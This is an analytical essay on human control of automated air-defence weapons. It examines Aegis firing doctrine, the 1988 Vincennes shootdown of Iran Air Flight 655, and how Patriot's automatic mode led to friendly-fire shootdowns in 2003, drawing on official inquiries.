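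Captains also write their rules within limits that engineers have set. Crews can't add a new kind of information to a track, make the radar more reliable or slow down the missile. But they can change the rules from one deployment to the next, so ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, goes too far for Aegis when it argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field.

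On balance, the Navy's case is convincing when Aegis is used as Galluch described, with narrow rules active for short periods and an officer's hand on the switch. But most of the control comes from that practice, which the equipment does not require. Calabrese said that Aegis could in theory have operated fully autonomously from its first day, and that how autonomously it operates depends on how much its users trust it. A crew using the same equipment would have far less control if it wrote broad rules and left the switch at green for weeks.

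The Navy also faces pressure to loosen the practice. Montgomery opens with a fictional scene in which the destroyer *Nitze* patrols the South China Sea with its switch off and an operator's permission required for every shot. Supersonic missiles hit the ship before the crew can stop them. In reality, a missile at three times the speed of sound takes about 25 seconds to reach a ship from the horizon, so a manual shot could easily come too late even if it took well under a minute, and even Semi-Auto would leave little margin. Montgomery concludes that relying on people to make up for low trust in the machine is becoming more dangerous, and that the Navy should work on making the machine more predictable and easier to understand.

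### Adding ballistic missile defence

In the 2000s the Navy began equipping Aegis ships to shoot down ballistic missiles. Rules set in advance are better suited to ballistic missiles than to aircraft, because no friendly aircraft flies like a ballistic missile. Crews also have very little time to respond. Calabrese, speaking for the manufacturer about current threats in general, said there is "really no time for the operator to be in the loop", and described operators who understand what the system is doing and step in only to stop it. Galluch wanted a person in the loop as much as possible, but accepted automatic firing for raids that would overwhelm the crew.

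For years, Aegis used one computer program to defend against aircraft and cruise missiles and another to defend against ballistic missiles. A ship could run only one at a time, so the crew switched between them according to the mission. A later version of Aegis, Baseline 9, combined the two. The radar then had to divide its effort between both jobs, so Lockheed Martin added a Mission Planner, which the crew uses to set that division in advance, based on the ship's position, its priorities and the threats it expects. Calabrese describes this as tuning the system for the most likely scenario that day.

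Doctrine statements had moved judgment about firing to an earlier time. The Mission Planner similarly moves judgment about detection, by having the crew decide in advance where the radar will search most intensively. If the crew guesses wrong, the radar may detect a missile late, and the crew can't recover the lost time by using the switch or a veto.

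## What did the Vincennes shootdown show about human control?

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire and turned the key, so a human was formally in control. But nearly everything he knew about the aircraft had come from a computer and been relayed to him aloud by other people, and some of it was wrong.

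The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Fogarty's team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's movements second by second and many of the crew's button presses. The team did not have the airliner's flight recorder, and the military was investigating its own side's mistake.

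### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking merchant ships, and the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Gulf. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* by mistake in 1987, new rules of engagement stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared.

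That morning an Iranian gunboat fired towards a helicopter from *Vincennes*. The cruiser and a frigate went after the boats, and *Vincennes* entered Iranian waters during the fight. They opened fire at 9:43, ship's time. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. Fogarty reconstructed what followed, with distances in nautical miles:

- 9:47: The ship's radar detects an aircraft 47 miles away, over the runway.
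- 9:49: The crew begins radio warnings.
- 9:50: An operator reports an Iranian F-14. The forward gun jams, and the ship turns so hard to bring the other gun to bear that books and equipment fall off the consoles.
- 9:51: Rogers's air-warfare adviser tells the task force commander that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away. The commander agrees, but wants a warning first.
- 9:52: The aircraft reaches 20 miles. Rogers holds fire, partly because the ship has picked up no fighter radar.
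- 9:53: Crew members report that the aircraft is descending.
- 9:54:05: Rogers turns the key.
- 9:54:43: Two missiles hit the airliner 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet.

The sequence from detection to impact took 7 minutes and 8 seconds. Rogers learned of a possible threat only about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire, and spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, put the time for the decision itself at less than a minute.

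### How an airliner became an F-14

The F-14 report came from a reply to an IFF radio challenge. Military aircraft can reply in Mode II, while any aircraft can use Mode III. Flight 655 used only Mode III, but the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

The supervisor's display showed replies from one patch of airspace, which did not move with the selected track. The supervisor selected the airliner when it was over the runway, then left the patch there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew several miles away. The weather was carrying signals unusually far that day, so Fogarty thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The main Aegis record for the airliner never contained a Mode II reply.

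A sailor also checked the airline timetable and found no matching flight. In *The Fog of War*, Navy historian Cox (2018) attributes this partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. One officer told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers acknowledged the remark, but nobody followed it up.

The mistaken F-14 label may have mattered less than it seems, because the task force had already ordered its ships to identify every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that Rogers would still have had to treat the aircraft as a possible attacker even without the F-14 report. If Crowe was right, the task force had made part of the identification before the airliner took off, and the crew needed evidence that it was harmless.

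The pilot could have provided that evidence by answering the radio, but he may not have heard the warnings or known they were meant for him. Cox notes that the crew sent them on military and civilian distress frequencies but not on the air traffic control frequencies. Ships in the Gulf each had only one radio for the civilian band, and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour. Crist later took steps to correct the order about tracks from Iran.

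### The altitude

A climbing aircraft is less likely to be attacking, so altitude was among the best clues the crew had. The tapes show that Flight 655 climbed steadily until the missiles hit it. Several sailors remembered something else:

| Distance from ship | Altitude Aegis recorded | Altitude a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
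| 15 miles | about 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The first and last recollections came from the same operator. Together they describe a descent of 4,200 feet, when the aircraft had actually climbed 4,550 feet. Recollections given after the event don't prove what anyone said at the time, but Fogarty concluded that Rogers did hear reports of falling altitude. The information reaching Rogers was correct until about 9:53:45, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The first false report came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire.

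Crist thought that report might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft could still have attacked even at 13,000 feet and Rogers was running out of room to shoot. The timing somewhat supports Crist, since Rogers had been willing to wait when the aircraft was 20 miles away. But a captain who wanted to fire before it came within 10 miles would have had to decide at about that moment anyway.

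Fogarty could not fully explain the error. The sailor calling out updates may have mixed up range and altitude, or given only the range and been misheard. A range falling from 15 to 9 miles can easily sound like an altitude falling from 15,000 to 9,000 feet. Fogarty traced one sailor's memory of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles struck, as it fell towards the sea.

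### Track 4474

Another explanation for the false descent involves the numbers that computers gave to tracks. American and allied ships shared their tracks over a radio data link. *Vincennes* first reported the airliner as track 4474, while the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft as 4131. The system on *Vincennes* recognised the two tracks as one aircraft and kept the number 4131. At 9:51 the British destroyer HMS *Manchester* reported a friendly jet over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away, under the number 4474.

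According to Cox, Rogers then asked what 4474 was doing, and someone correctly answered that it was descending at 450 knots. But Rogers meant a different aircraft, because the number 4474 now belonged to an American jet coming down to land on its carrier.

The tapes partly support this account. At 9:52 an operator on *Vincennes* called up track 4474 for five seconds, and the system showed a speed of 448 knots. After the shootdown, the crew reported a target speed of 445 knots. The airliner's recorded speed just before launch was 385 knots, so the crew's figure is much closer to the distant jet's speed.

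But Track 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, by about 9:53:45, and Fogarty dated the false altitude reports later than that. The mix-up could therefore have first suggested that the aircraft was fast and descending, but it probably doesn't explain why a sailor kept reporting this as the airliner came within 11 miles.

Fogarty also found no "track crossover" on the data link, meaning that no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once. This doesn't rule out the mix-up, which required only that a person remember the old number after the computer had changed it. A later Naval Postgraduate School paper, *The Vicennes incident*, treats the swapped numbers as one possible explanation, which seems about right.

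A further reason for caution is that Johns Hopkins APL (2009) described much of what people had written about the shootdown as incorrect. It did so when announcing a talk in which Reuben Pitts, who led the analysis of the Aegis data for Fogarty, would counter several "myths" about the shootdown. The announcement doesn't list the myths, so it isn't evidence for or against the story of track 4474.

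### What USS Sides saw

Commander David Carlson, the captain of *Sides*, reached a better judgment with a less capable ship. He had the ship's missile radar lock on to the aircraft, because a fighter pilot would probably get a warning and react. The aircraft did not react, gave off no fighter radar signals, and kept climbing. Carlson concluded that it was an airliner, but Cox writes that he assumed the Aegis cruiser had a better picture and did not pass his assessment on.

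In Fogarty's slightly different record, the captain of *Sides* judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because of how it was passing his ship, and then turned his attention to another Iranian aircraft. A sailor on *Sides* had recognised a regular passenger flight and recalled reporting it, but the officer who should have received the report did not remember hearing it. Another witness described people shouting about a commercial aircraft.

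The example of *Sides* shows that the available evidence was good enough for a correct judgment. But the comparison is imperfect, because *Sides* was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying straight at it. Carlson also risked less by judging the aircraft harmless than Rogers would have, since Rogers had to protect a ship in its path.

### Stress, design or deference?

The official explanation was human error under stress. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously make the evidence fit what they are convinced is happening. The sailor calling out the altitude believed the aircraft was an F-14 and used every gap on a crowded voice circuit to keep the officers' attention on it. Fogarty found no culpable conduct. In papers released by the U.S. Department of Defense, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci told Crist to withdraw a censure of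 one officer.

The Navy had some reason to favor this explanation. Time's *Blaming men not machines* reported in 1988 that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the inquiry would discredit Aegis. Still, the tapes are strong evidence that the radar worked and that people misreported what it measured. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if the computer's data had been the only source. Automation bias is a poor description of the altitude error, because the crew would have done better to trust the machine more.

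A clearer altitude display would also have helped. Rogers and the senior officers mainly watched four large screens that showed tracks on a flat map and could not display live altitude. Altitude appeared on a smaller readout at each console, and someone had to compare it with an earlier reading to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crowe insisted that Aegis had performed as designed, but recommended showing this on the large screens. Fogarty proposed adding altitude to those screens and making the IFF patch follow the selected track. Given these recommendations, it is hard to blame only the operators.

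Rogers had also unintentionally weakened a human check through a reasonable staffing decision made for a different purpose. For operations in the Gulf, Rogers put a trusted officer in charge of the air picture and also had that officer talk to headquarters by radio. A less experienced officer replaced the usual air defence coordinator and ended up working mostly as a console operator. Crist thought this had removed a second check on what the ship's operators were reporting. The trusted officer could have seen the true altitude by glancing at the console but passed on the false report instead, so nobody independently checked the most important number.

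Deference explains more of what happened outside the ship. Carlson kept quiet because *Vincennes* had Aegis. The task force commander approved the engagement partly out of confidence in Rogers and the system, and had no usable live data to check the F-14 report against. The approval therefore relied on the same mistaken identification as Rogers's decision and was not an independent human judgment.

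Stress and poor design account for most of what went wrong aboard *Vincennes*, and deference helps explain why nobody elsewhere corrected it. The crew was short of time partly because the decision to chase the gunboats had helped put them in a gunfight under a civilian air route. Crowe blamed Iran for starting the fight and geography for the short warning, but Cox reports that some officers in the Gulf thought Rogers's aggressiveness had put the ship in that position.

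### Who chose to fire?

A person authorised the launch, and the Aegis computer did not select the airliner for attack. The case is therefore evidence about how people judge when they rely on information that machines produce and colleagues relay, not about how often a machine would choose the wrong target by itself.

The shootdown is also evidence against the idea that extra manual steps will make people reconsider. In the last minute, the officer at the air-defence console repeatedly pressed buttons in the wrong order, and the system kept displaying a prompt to select a weapon. The delay gave the crew a little more time, but they spent it trying to complete the launch. By Bode and Watts's proposed test, the crew had a formal chance to question the target but little practical capacity to do so.

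Whether automatic fire would have been safer depends on the rule. Under a narrow doctrine statement for fast objects below 100 metres, the system would not have fired at an airliner at about 4,000 metres. But it would have fired if the rule had covered anything approaching from Iran without a friendly IFF reply, and nothing in that rule would have made it wait at 20 miles.

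## How did Patriot's automatic mode become normal practice?

The captain of *Vincennes* relied on what people told him about a computer's data but turned the firing key himself, whereas a Patriot battery in automatic mode fires unless somebody stops it. When the US Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it issued guidance against using that mode. By 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war, automatic operation was routine.

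Much of the public evidence about the years in between comes from Hawley, the Army psychologist. Before the shootdowns, Hawley opposed relying on automatic mode, but wrote most of this history after them, so the account may be tidier than the events were. Other documents support much of it, but not all.

### Logic for a nuclear war

Hawley once asked an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the rules for automatic mode had come from. The engineer said they came from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down nuclear missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once Safeguard's crew gave approval, its computer controlled most of the fighting.

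That much automation suited Safeguard. During a nuclear attack, an object arriving at the edge of space is very probably a warhead, and wasting an interceptor does far less harm than letting a warhead through. But Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

The difference matters even if the software rarely makes mistakes. In 30 days of war in 2003, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), crews would have seen about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the tracks labeled as missiles would have been friendly aircraft. The actual risk may have been greater, because some 60 Patriot units were watching the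 sky, which gave the software millions of chances to make a mistake.

Hawley's story about Safeguard is hearsay from one unnamed engineer. Even if the engineer was wrong about where the rules came from, there is good evidence that they did not suit the 2003 war. The Board also concluded that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating was designed for heavy missile attacks and fitted that war poorly, and it finished its work in June 2004, months before Hawley's team reported on the shootdowns.

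Crews also had few ways to correct the machine. Hawley complains that automatic mode offered few "decision leverage points", moments when an operator could influence an engagement while the computer handled the rest. The choice was mostly between full automation and none. In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, Hawley (1994) suggested a finer division of labour, in which operators could identify tracks largely by hand and then let the machine engage them. Patriot's rules were mostly fixed in software that its operators could not see.

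By 2003 crews could turn on automatic mode only for ballistic missiles. But the software classified the tracks, so if it misclassified an aircraft as a ballistic missile, the system would automatically fire at the aircraft.

### A mode the Army advised against

Hawley worked on studies for Patriot's development from the late 1970s until 1984. Some people in the Army wanted automatic as the preferred operating mode, but the early studies suggested that it was unsuitable against aircraft. Its rules were too "brittle", meaning they worked poorly in unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's first guidance was consistent with those findings, but the Army kept the mode, partly because the logic already existed and partly because it might be needed in a Cold War emergency.

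Crews could therefore turn on automatic mode whenever they liked, and the only restraint was the guidance against it. The Army's 1987 operating manual left the choice of mode to each unit's standing procedures, so the advice against automatic mode either was in another document or had already begun to weaken.

Hawley treats the move from semi-automatic to automatic mode as a break, although the difference between the two can blur in practice. Semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than Hawk, an older missile system, and its operators still made the decisions. In automatic mode they watched for mistakes, which people do badly. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites research showing that even motivated operators struggle to keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little is happening.

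*The Patriot Missile System* (Barbera, 1994) gives further reasons for caution, reporting that tests in 1979 and 1980 revealed shortfalls in identifying targets. Barbera was an Army major who used the Patriot project office's records and judged the programme a success, so this is useful evidence from outside Hawley's circle. In the 1984 trial that cleared Patriot for deployment to Germany, it successfully engaged 92 per cent of 262 hostile targets, but Barbera's list of results includes no figure for friendly aircraft that it would have shot down.

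### From aircraft to ballistic missiles

The Army had wanted Patriot to stop Soviet aircraft over Europe. In 1983 the outgoing project manager, Brigadier General Max Bunyard, and his successor, Donald Infante, discussed how it could also counter a growing missile threat. Barbera traces two upgrades to that conversation, both meant to counter tactical ballistic missiles, which have a short range and follow a mostly unpowered arc.

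The Army completed the first upgrade, PAC-1, in December 1988. It changed only the software and gave Patriot a limited defence against one class of missile. An Army bulletin put the software's cost at $32 million and estimated that new hardware would have cost far more. The second upgrade, PAC-2, added new software and a better warhead and fuze. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Army had only three PAC-2 missiles, so the project manager pressed the contractor, Raytheon, to speed up production.

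Changing the software was cheap and fast, but because the radar and launchers stayed the same, it was easy to overlook that the crew's work had changed. After PAC-1, soldiers had to defend against targets that left them far less time to react.

Barbera's figures for the 1991 Gulf War show how little. Patriot radars picked up Iraqi Scud missiles 35 to 50 miles away, and most intercepts took place within 15 miles. The Scuds flew at about 2,000 metres per second:

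- from 50 miles out to 15 miles: 56,000 m ÷ 2,000 m/s = 28 seconds
- from 35 miles out to 15 miles: 32,000 m ÷ 2,000 m/s = 16 seconds.

The Patriot missile's flight used up part of that time. In the seconds left, the crew or the system had to recognise the Scud, work out where it would land, decide whether that place needed defending, and choose a launcher. The task was too complex and the time too short for people to do this step by step, so even Hawley accepts that missile defence needed more automation than semi-automatic mode provided.

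### The Scuds of 1991

Crews put Patriot into automatic mode against the Scuds. Hawley calls this the start of "a brave new era of lethal autonomy", and Hawley and colleagues write that Patriot operated in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode" against missiles in both Gulf wars. Some outside support comes from Barbera's summary of a 1992 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. Its auditors described records that sometimes showed whether "the Patriot system, or the system's operator" had judged a target threatening and launched missiles at it. That wording suggests that the system at least sometimes fired by itself, but it doesn't show how often.

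The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war. It first claimed success rates above 80 per cent in Saudi Arabia and above 50 per cent in Israel, and later lowered these figures to 70 and 40 per cent. The auditors concluded that nobody had the data to determine how well Patriot had performed.

Even an accurate success rate would have been poor evidence for using automatic mode routinely, because it would have measured how often Patriot destroyed Scuds, not how often it might mistake a friendly aircraft for one. The only evidence from the war about such mistakes was anecdotal. Hawley mentions several reports of "close calls", in which Patriot in automatic mode misclassified or misidentified tracks and nearly caused a friendly-fire incident, but gives no dates or units. These reports were easy to ignore because Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft during the war.

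In the last days of the war, a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* attributes the failure to stop it to a timing error in Patriot's software, which made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a fix, but they had given it low priority because they thought crews were unlikely to run the computer for so long. The fault made Patriot miss a missile, not fire at a friendly aircraft, but it showed that the software could fail because its developers had guessed wrong about how soldiers would use it.

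### "Trusting the system without question"

According to Hawley, success made the Army complacent, and complacency led it to rely on automatic mode. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The phrase appears to come from the Army's own classified inquiries into the 2003 shootdowns, which would make it more than Hawley's opinion. The Defense Science Board also found that training had taught Patriot operators to trust the software.

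Training left crews poorly prepared to do anything other than rely on automatic mode. It consisted largely of drills, which teach a crew to carry out a known procedure quickly. Drills work well for setting up a launcher. They are less useful for deciding whether a track the computer has classified as a missile might be an aircraft, because a crew can perform every step correctly and still shoot down the wrong target.

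The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the battery's control station and at the battalion headquarters that directed several batteries. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley cites research suggesting that operators of systems like Patriot need several years of full-time work just to become competent, and says the Army's personnel system made it hard to keep them in one job that long. He observed these staffing problems from 2004 onwards, when two wars were contributing to them, so his account is weaker evidence about the 1990s.

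Hawley gives no figures for the cuts in training and experience after 1991, but the cuts fit what the Army had expected of Patriot from the start. The 1960s studies that led to Patriot called for a system that needed few people, and its developers assumed that automation would reduce the need for training. But even when a machine does most of the work, someone who has to catch its mistakes needs to know the work at least as well as someone who does it by hand. In the 1994 report, Hawley passed on a warning from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that automated systems might be "riding on the skills of former manual operators". Later operators would never have had the chance to learn those skills.

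### Warnings before 2003

In 1992 Hawley was working on an automation project at Fort Bliss in Texas, home of the Army's air defence school. Hawley had read the research on how people work with automated systems and concluded that the Army would have trouble if it kept using automatic mode. Talking to the people who developed the system and its training "got nowhere", so Hawley made the case in a paper, which was not published until 2005.

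The 1994 report is better evidence of how good the original warning was than the published version, which discusses the 2003 war and cites research from after 1992. The report covers work from October 1992 to September 1993, so Hawley wrote it without knowing what would happen in Iraq. He already argued that operators had become supervisors of a computer, while developers and trainers still treated them as manual controllers with more complicated equipment. He predicted that supervisors would lose track of the situation and that their skills would decay.

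Hawley also had doubts about semi-automatic mode. It kept operators involved by making them press keys and switches for tasks the machine could have handled better. He thought this gave the impression of a meaningful human role, but that human control had to mean more than "perfunctory participation".

So Hawley foresaw the main problem. But the 1994 report is about automation in general. It contains no argument against automatic mode and doesn't single out the danger to friendly aircraft, and one criticism in it is that poorly prepared operators fail to get the full benefit of automation. The only evidence for the more specific warning of 1992 is Hawley's later account, including his recollection that a warrant officer from the Army's inquiry said the old paper had predicted everything that happened.

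The project was meant to produce a simulator for testing different ways of dividing the work between operators and the computer. Hawley acknowledged that he did not know which would work, and noted that adding more modes could leave operators unsure which one they were in. The contract ended for lack of money before the simulator was complete.

The evidence that Patriot misidentified objects depends less on Hawley. The Defense Science Board wrote that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and that it was "puzzled" that nobody had made sure the problem was properly fixed. In 1993 the project office required that Patriot's next upgrade, PAC-3, reliably tell aircraft from ballistic missiles. Hawley also reports that the automatic logic misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests.

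Developers kept looking for technical solutions, such as more artificial intelligence, but their software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and training and operating procedures didn't cover it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's known errors, but never tested whether they could. Operators had to doubt the software to catch those errors, yet the Army was teaching them to trust it.

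### Why the Army's reviewers missed it

The Army had set up a programme called MANPRINT in the mid-1980s to catch problems of this kind. It required reviewers to examine how well new equipment suited the soldiers who would use it. After the shootdowns, an Army official asked how 20 years of these reviews could have missed so much, and Hawley went back through the available reports to find out.

The early reviewers had mostly checked controls, displays and symbols, and had used questionnaires to ask soldiers and experts for their opinions. These are reasonable ways to assess equipment that people operate by hand, but a crew could find every button and still be unable to tell when the computer was wrong. As Patriot became more automated, the reviewers went on assessing it much as before. Questionnaires were little help, because soldiers who didn't understand the new functions couldn't report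 what they were missing.

When a test did show that operators were struggling, reviewers and developers usually called it an isolated training issue that units could fix later, and most of these issues were never fixed. Calling them training issues also understated the problem, because it implied that the job was sound and the soldiers just needed more practice. Hawley came to doubt that any amount of training would make people reliable at supervising such a system.

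The programme made this worse by dividing its work into separate fields, including equipment design, staffing and training. Automation had changed what operators did, and therefore what they needed to know and how long they needed to stay in the job. This problem fell partly within every field, but nobody was responsible for all of it. The reviewers could also have learned from a recent example, the *Vincennes* shootdown of 1988, which specialists in human error discussed widely, but Hawley found no mention of it in the Patriot reviews.

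Hawley belonged to the community that carried out these reviews, so the criticism is partly self-criticism, which makes it more credible. But Hawley acknowledges that it is a judgment in hindsight, and it covers only the documents that were available. Ding reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that Patriot's developers waited to get user feedback until the software was nearly finished, when it was too late to change much. This support is only partly independent, since Ding relies on Hawley's 2017 report and an interview with Hawley. But Ding also cites 1983 congressional testimony that the Army had gone ahead with producing Patriot even though tests had found major problems.

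### What the Army decided, and what it didn't

The Army explicitly decided to give Patriot a defence against ballistic missiles. It paid for the upgrades, tested them and rushed them into service as war approached, and the names, dates and costs are on record. These decisions were defensible because the Scud threat was real and the Army had nothing else in production that could stop the missiles.

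But the Army paid little attention to how the missile defence upgrades would change the crew's job, and did not examine that change as a separate decision. Operators who had once decided whether to fire now had only seconds to notice that the computer was about to fire at the wrong target. According to Hawley, designers and testers largely neglected the questions of which tasks automation would leave to the operators, whether people could do those tasks, how to train them, and how reliable the crew and the machine would be together.

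In the 1980s, Congress passed a law requiring an "affirmative human decision" before strategic defences could fire. Hawley cites this law in discussing Patriot's requirement for human control, but its wording covers defences that attack ballistic missiles early in their flight, and Patriot attacks them near the end.

It is less clear whether anyone formally reversed the 1984 guidance. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army "had chosen" automatic mode after the Gulf War, which sounds like a decision, but ten years earlier Hawley had written that developers and users "edged into" the situation "by degrees". Both accounts could be true if commanders chose automatic mode for one war and never went back. An order withdrawing the old guidance may exist in classified files, but Hawley, who was arguing with the Army about this question in 1992, doesn't mention one.

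## What happened in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar that was tracking the pilot's jet. Patriot's job in this war was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, it had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. Both shootdowns began when software falsely reported a missile. Soldiers approved the first launch. The second was probably automatic, and the officer who triggered it seems to have meant only to get ready to fire.

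### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams. British documents give the date as 22 March because it was 11:48 p.m. GMT. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an RAF inquiry. The investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

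The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair and had just begun its descent, following the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a track marked as an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. An IFF challenge got no response, and the crew fired.

The software had compared the track's flight path with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on Iraq's known weapons. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal (2004) that "many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria". McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the accident, adds that battalion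 headquarters could have told the crew by radio to narrow the criteria, and that the crew could have typed in the new ones. If so, people in Kuwait could have corrected this part of how the software classified tracks before the war began.

IFF was supposed to catch such a mistake. Coalition aircraft used two kinds of reply, an unencrypted one called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. Ground crew had tested the Mode 4 equipment on the Tornado, ZG710, before engine start, and an RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the investigators found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any challenge during its mission. They thought a power supply had probably failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The RAF had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the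 crew could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

The investigators listed the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. But if the power failure had shut down the aircraft's IFF completely, loading the codes would have made no difference, because the aircraft could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

The lack of a reply is also weak evidence of a missile. A correct reply shows that an aircraft is friendly, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter won't reply, and neither will a missile. Patriot's software had already counted the missing reply as one sign of a missile, so the crew were reusing the same evidence when they relied on it to confirm the label.

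### One minute, without headquarters

Another of the eight contributory factors was "autonomous" operation. In the British summary, this means that the battery had no direct link to its battalion headquarters, not that it fired by itself. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. FlightGlobal wrote that the missing equipment restricted the battery to "autonomous mode" and that this caused the wrong classification, which makes the term sound like a software setting. But according to the Ministry's summary, the crew launched the missile. By then, automatic mode covered only ballistic missiles, and this track was labelled as something else.

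A working data link would have shown the crew more of what other units knew about the airspace. According to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army website, the other Tornado's IFF was working and both aircraft were following the agreed rules for returning. A crew that knew this would have had good reason to doubt that the second track was a missile. McCarthy thinks the radio relay was too slow for the crew to ask headquarters in time, which left Mode 4 as their only evidence of whose aircraft it was.

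The Ministry says the crew had about one minute to decide. Cummings's ten-second figure for Patriot crews in this war is the time they had to veto a launch in automatic mode, so it doesn't apply to a launch that a crew had to approve. The Cove gives three minutes from the first classification to the destruction of the aircraft. That period includes the missile's flight and perhaps some time before the crew had to choose, so it is consistent with the one-minute figure.

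The crew's one-minute deadline may have depended on the software wrongly labelling the aircraft a missile. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) says the aircraft was about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time. But covering 16 miles in a minute requires about 430 metres per second, which is supersonic and much too fast for a jet coming in to land. At 250 metres per second, a Tornado would have needed more than 100 seconds. The deadline was therefore probably based on how soon a missile would arrive, so the wrong label also reduced the time the crew thought they had to question it.

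Waiting was probably the best check available. The investigators concluded that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army had taught Patriot crews not to wait. The crew had completed its training, but that training covered missiles in general, not Iraq's, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The battery had also successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, which is unlikely to have made the crew more sceptical.

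The US and British governments emphasised different causes. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause and named the broad criteria and the rules of engagement alongside the IFF failure. The British account is more convincing, because the IFF failure does not explain why a descending aircraft that sent no IFF reply met the conditions for an attack.

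Both governments agreed that the crew had followed the rules, so the rules allowed soldiers to shoot down a friendly aircraft. A person approved the launch but met none of the conditions that Bode and Watts set for meaningful control. The crew did not know which aircraft the software was likely to mislabel, knew little about what else was flying nearby, and had no independent way to check the software's label.

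### The F-16

The next day an American F-16 was flying about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf when a Patriot radar locked on to it. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

Sources disagree about the date of the attack. FlightGlobal gives 25 March, but Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), a news agency report from that day, says it happened on Monday (24 March). A Central Command spokesman quoted by Fox News also said Monday. 25 March is probably the day the military announced the incident.

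The battery's actions are less clear. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes it as locking on in preparation for firing, but a radar can track an aircraft without its crew intending to shoot. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the soldiers had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If that were true, nobody would have been at the console to stop a launch. But neither the Army's public statement nor the Defense Science Board's summary mentions it, and the claim needs better evidence. The Board counts the incident as a third case of friendly fire, even though Patriot didn't fire.

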